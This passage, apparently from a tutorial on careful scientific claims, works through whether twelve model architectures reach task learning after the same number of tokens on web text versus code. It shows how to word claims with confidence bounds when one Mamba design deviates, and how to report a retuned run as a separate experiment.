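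**The designs agree only on web text.** All 12 agree on web text with AdamW, and the six in the crossed part also agree there with Muon. On code, however, their onsets range from 95 to 260 million tokens. The same three designs are the slowest with both optimizers, which would happen only once in 20 times if the order were pure luck. The claim has to name the dataset:

> On this web text, at least 78% of the designs learn the task after about the same number of tokens, but the six designs tested on code did not.

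The researcher should not say that prose produces agreement and code prevents it, because the study has only one dataset of each kind and the two differ in many other ways. If the designs had agreed on the onset within each dataset, but the onset had differed between datasets, such as 170 million tokens for web text and 120 million for code, the researcher could claim that architecture made little difference on either dataset but that the onset depended on the data.

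**One design deviates.** Eleven designs agree, but one Mamba design needs 240 million tokens, 41% more than the median. All three of its seeds are late. "All designs agree" is now false. With one exception in 12, the upper bound on the share of exceptions is 34%, which permits this claim:

> With 95% confidence, at least 66% of the designs learn the task after about the same number of tokens when trained on this web text with AdamW. One Mamba design took 41% more tokens.

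The other two Mamba designs agree with the rest, so the result does not show that Mamba's layers cause the delay. Reveron-Fonseca's experiment shows how easily such an explanation can go wrong. The recurrent agent beat the smaller one without memory by 25 percentage points. This looked like the benefit of memory, but most of it came from knowing the time. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free network of the same size the current time step as an extra input, it came within 3.3 points of the recurrent agent on new maps.

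A poorly chosen learning rate may explain the late Mamba design. The researcher can retune the learning rate and train new seeds, but should report those runs as a second experiment. If the design then agrees with the others, the original count is still 11 of 12, and the new result supports a claim about the learning rate.
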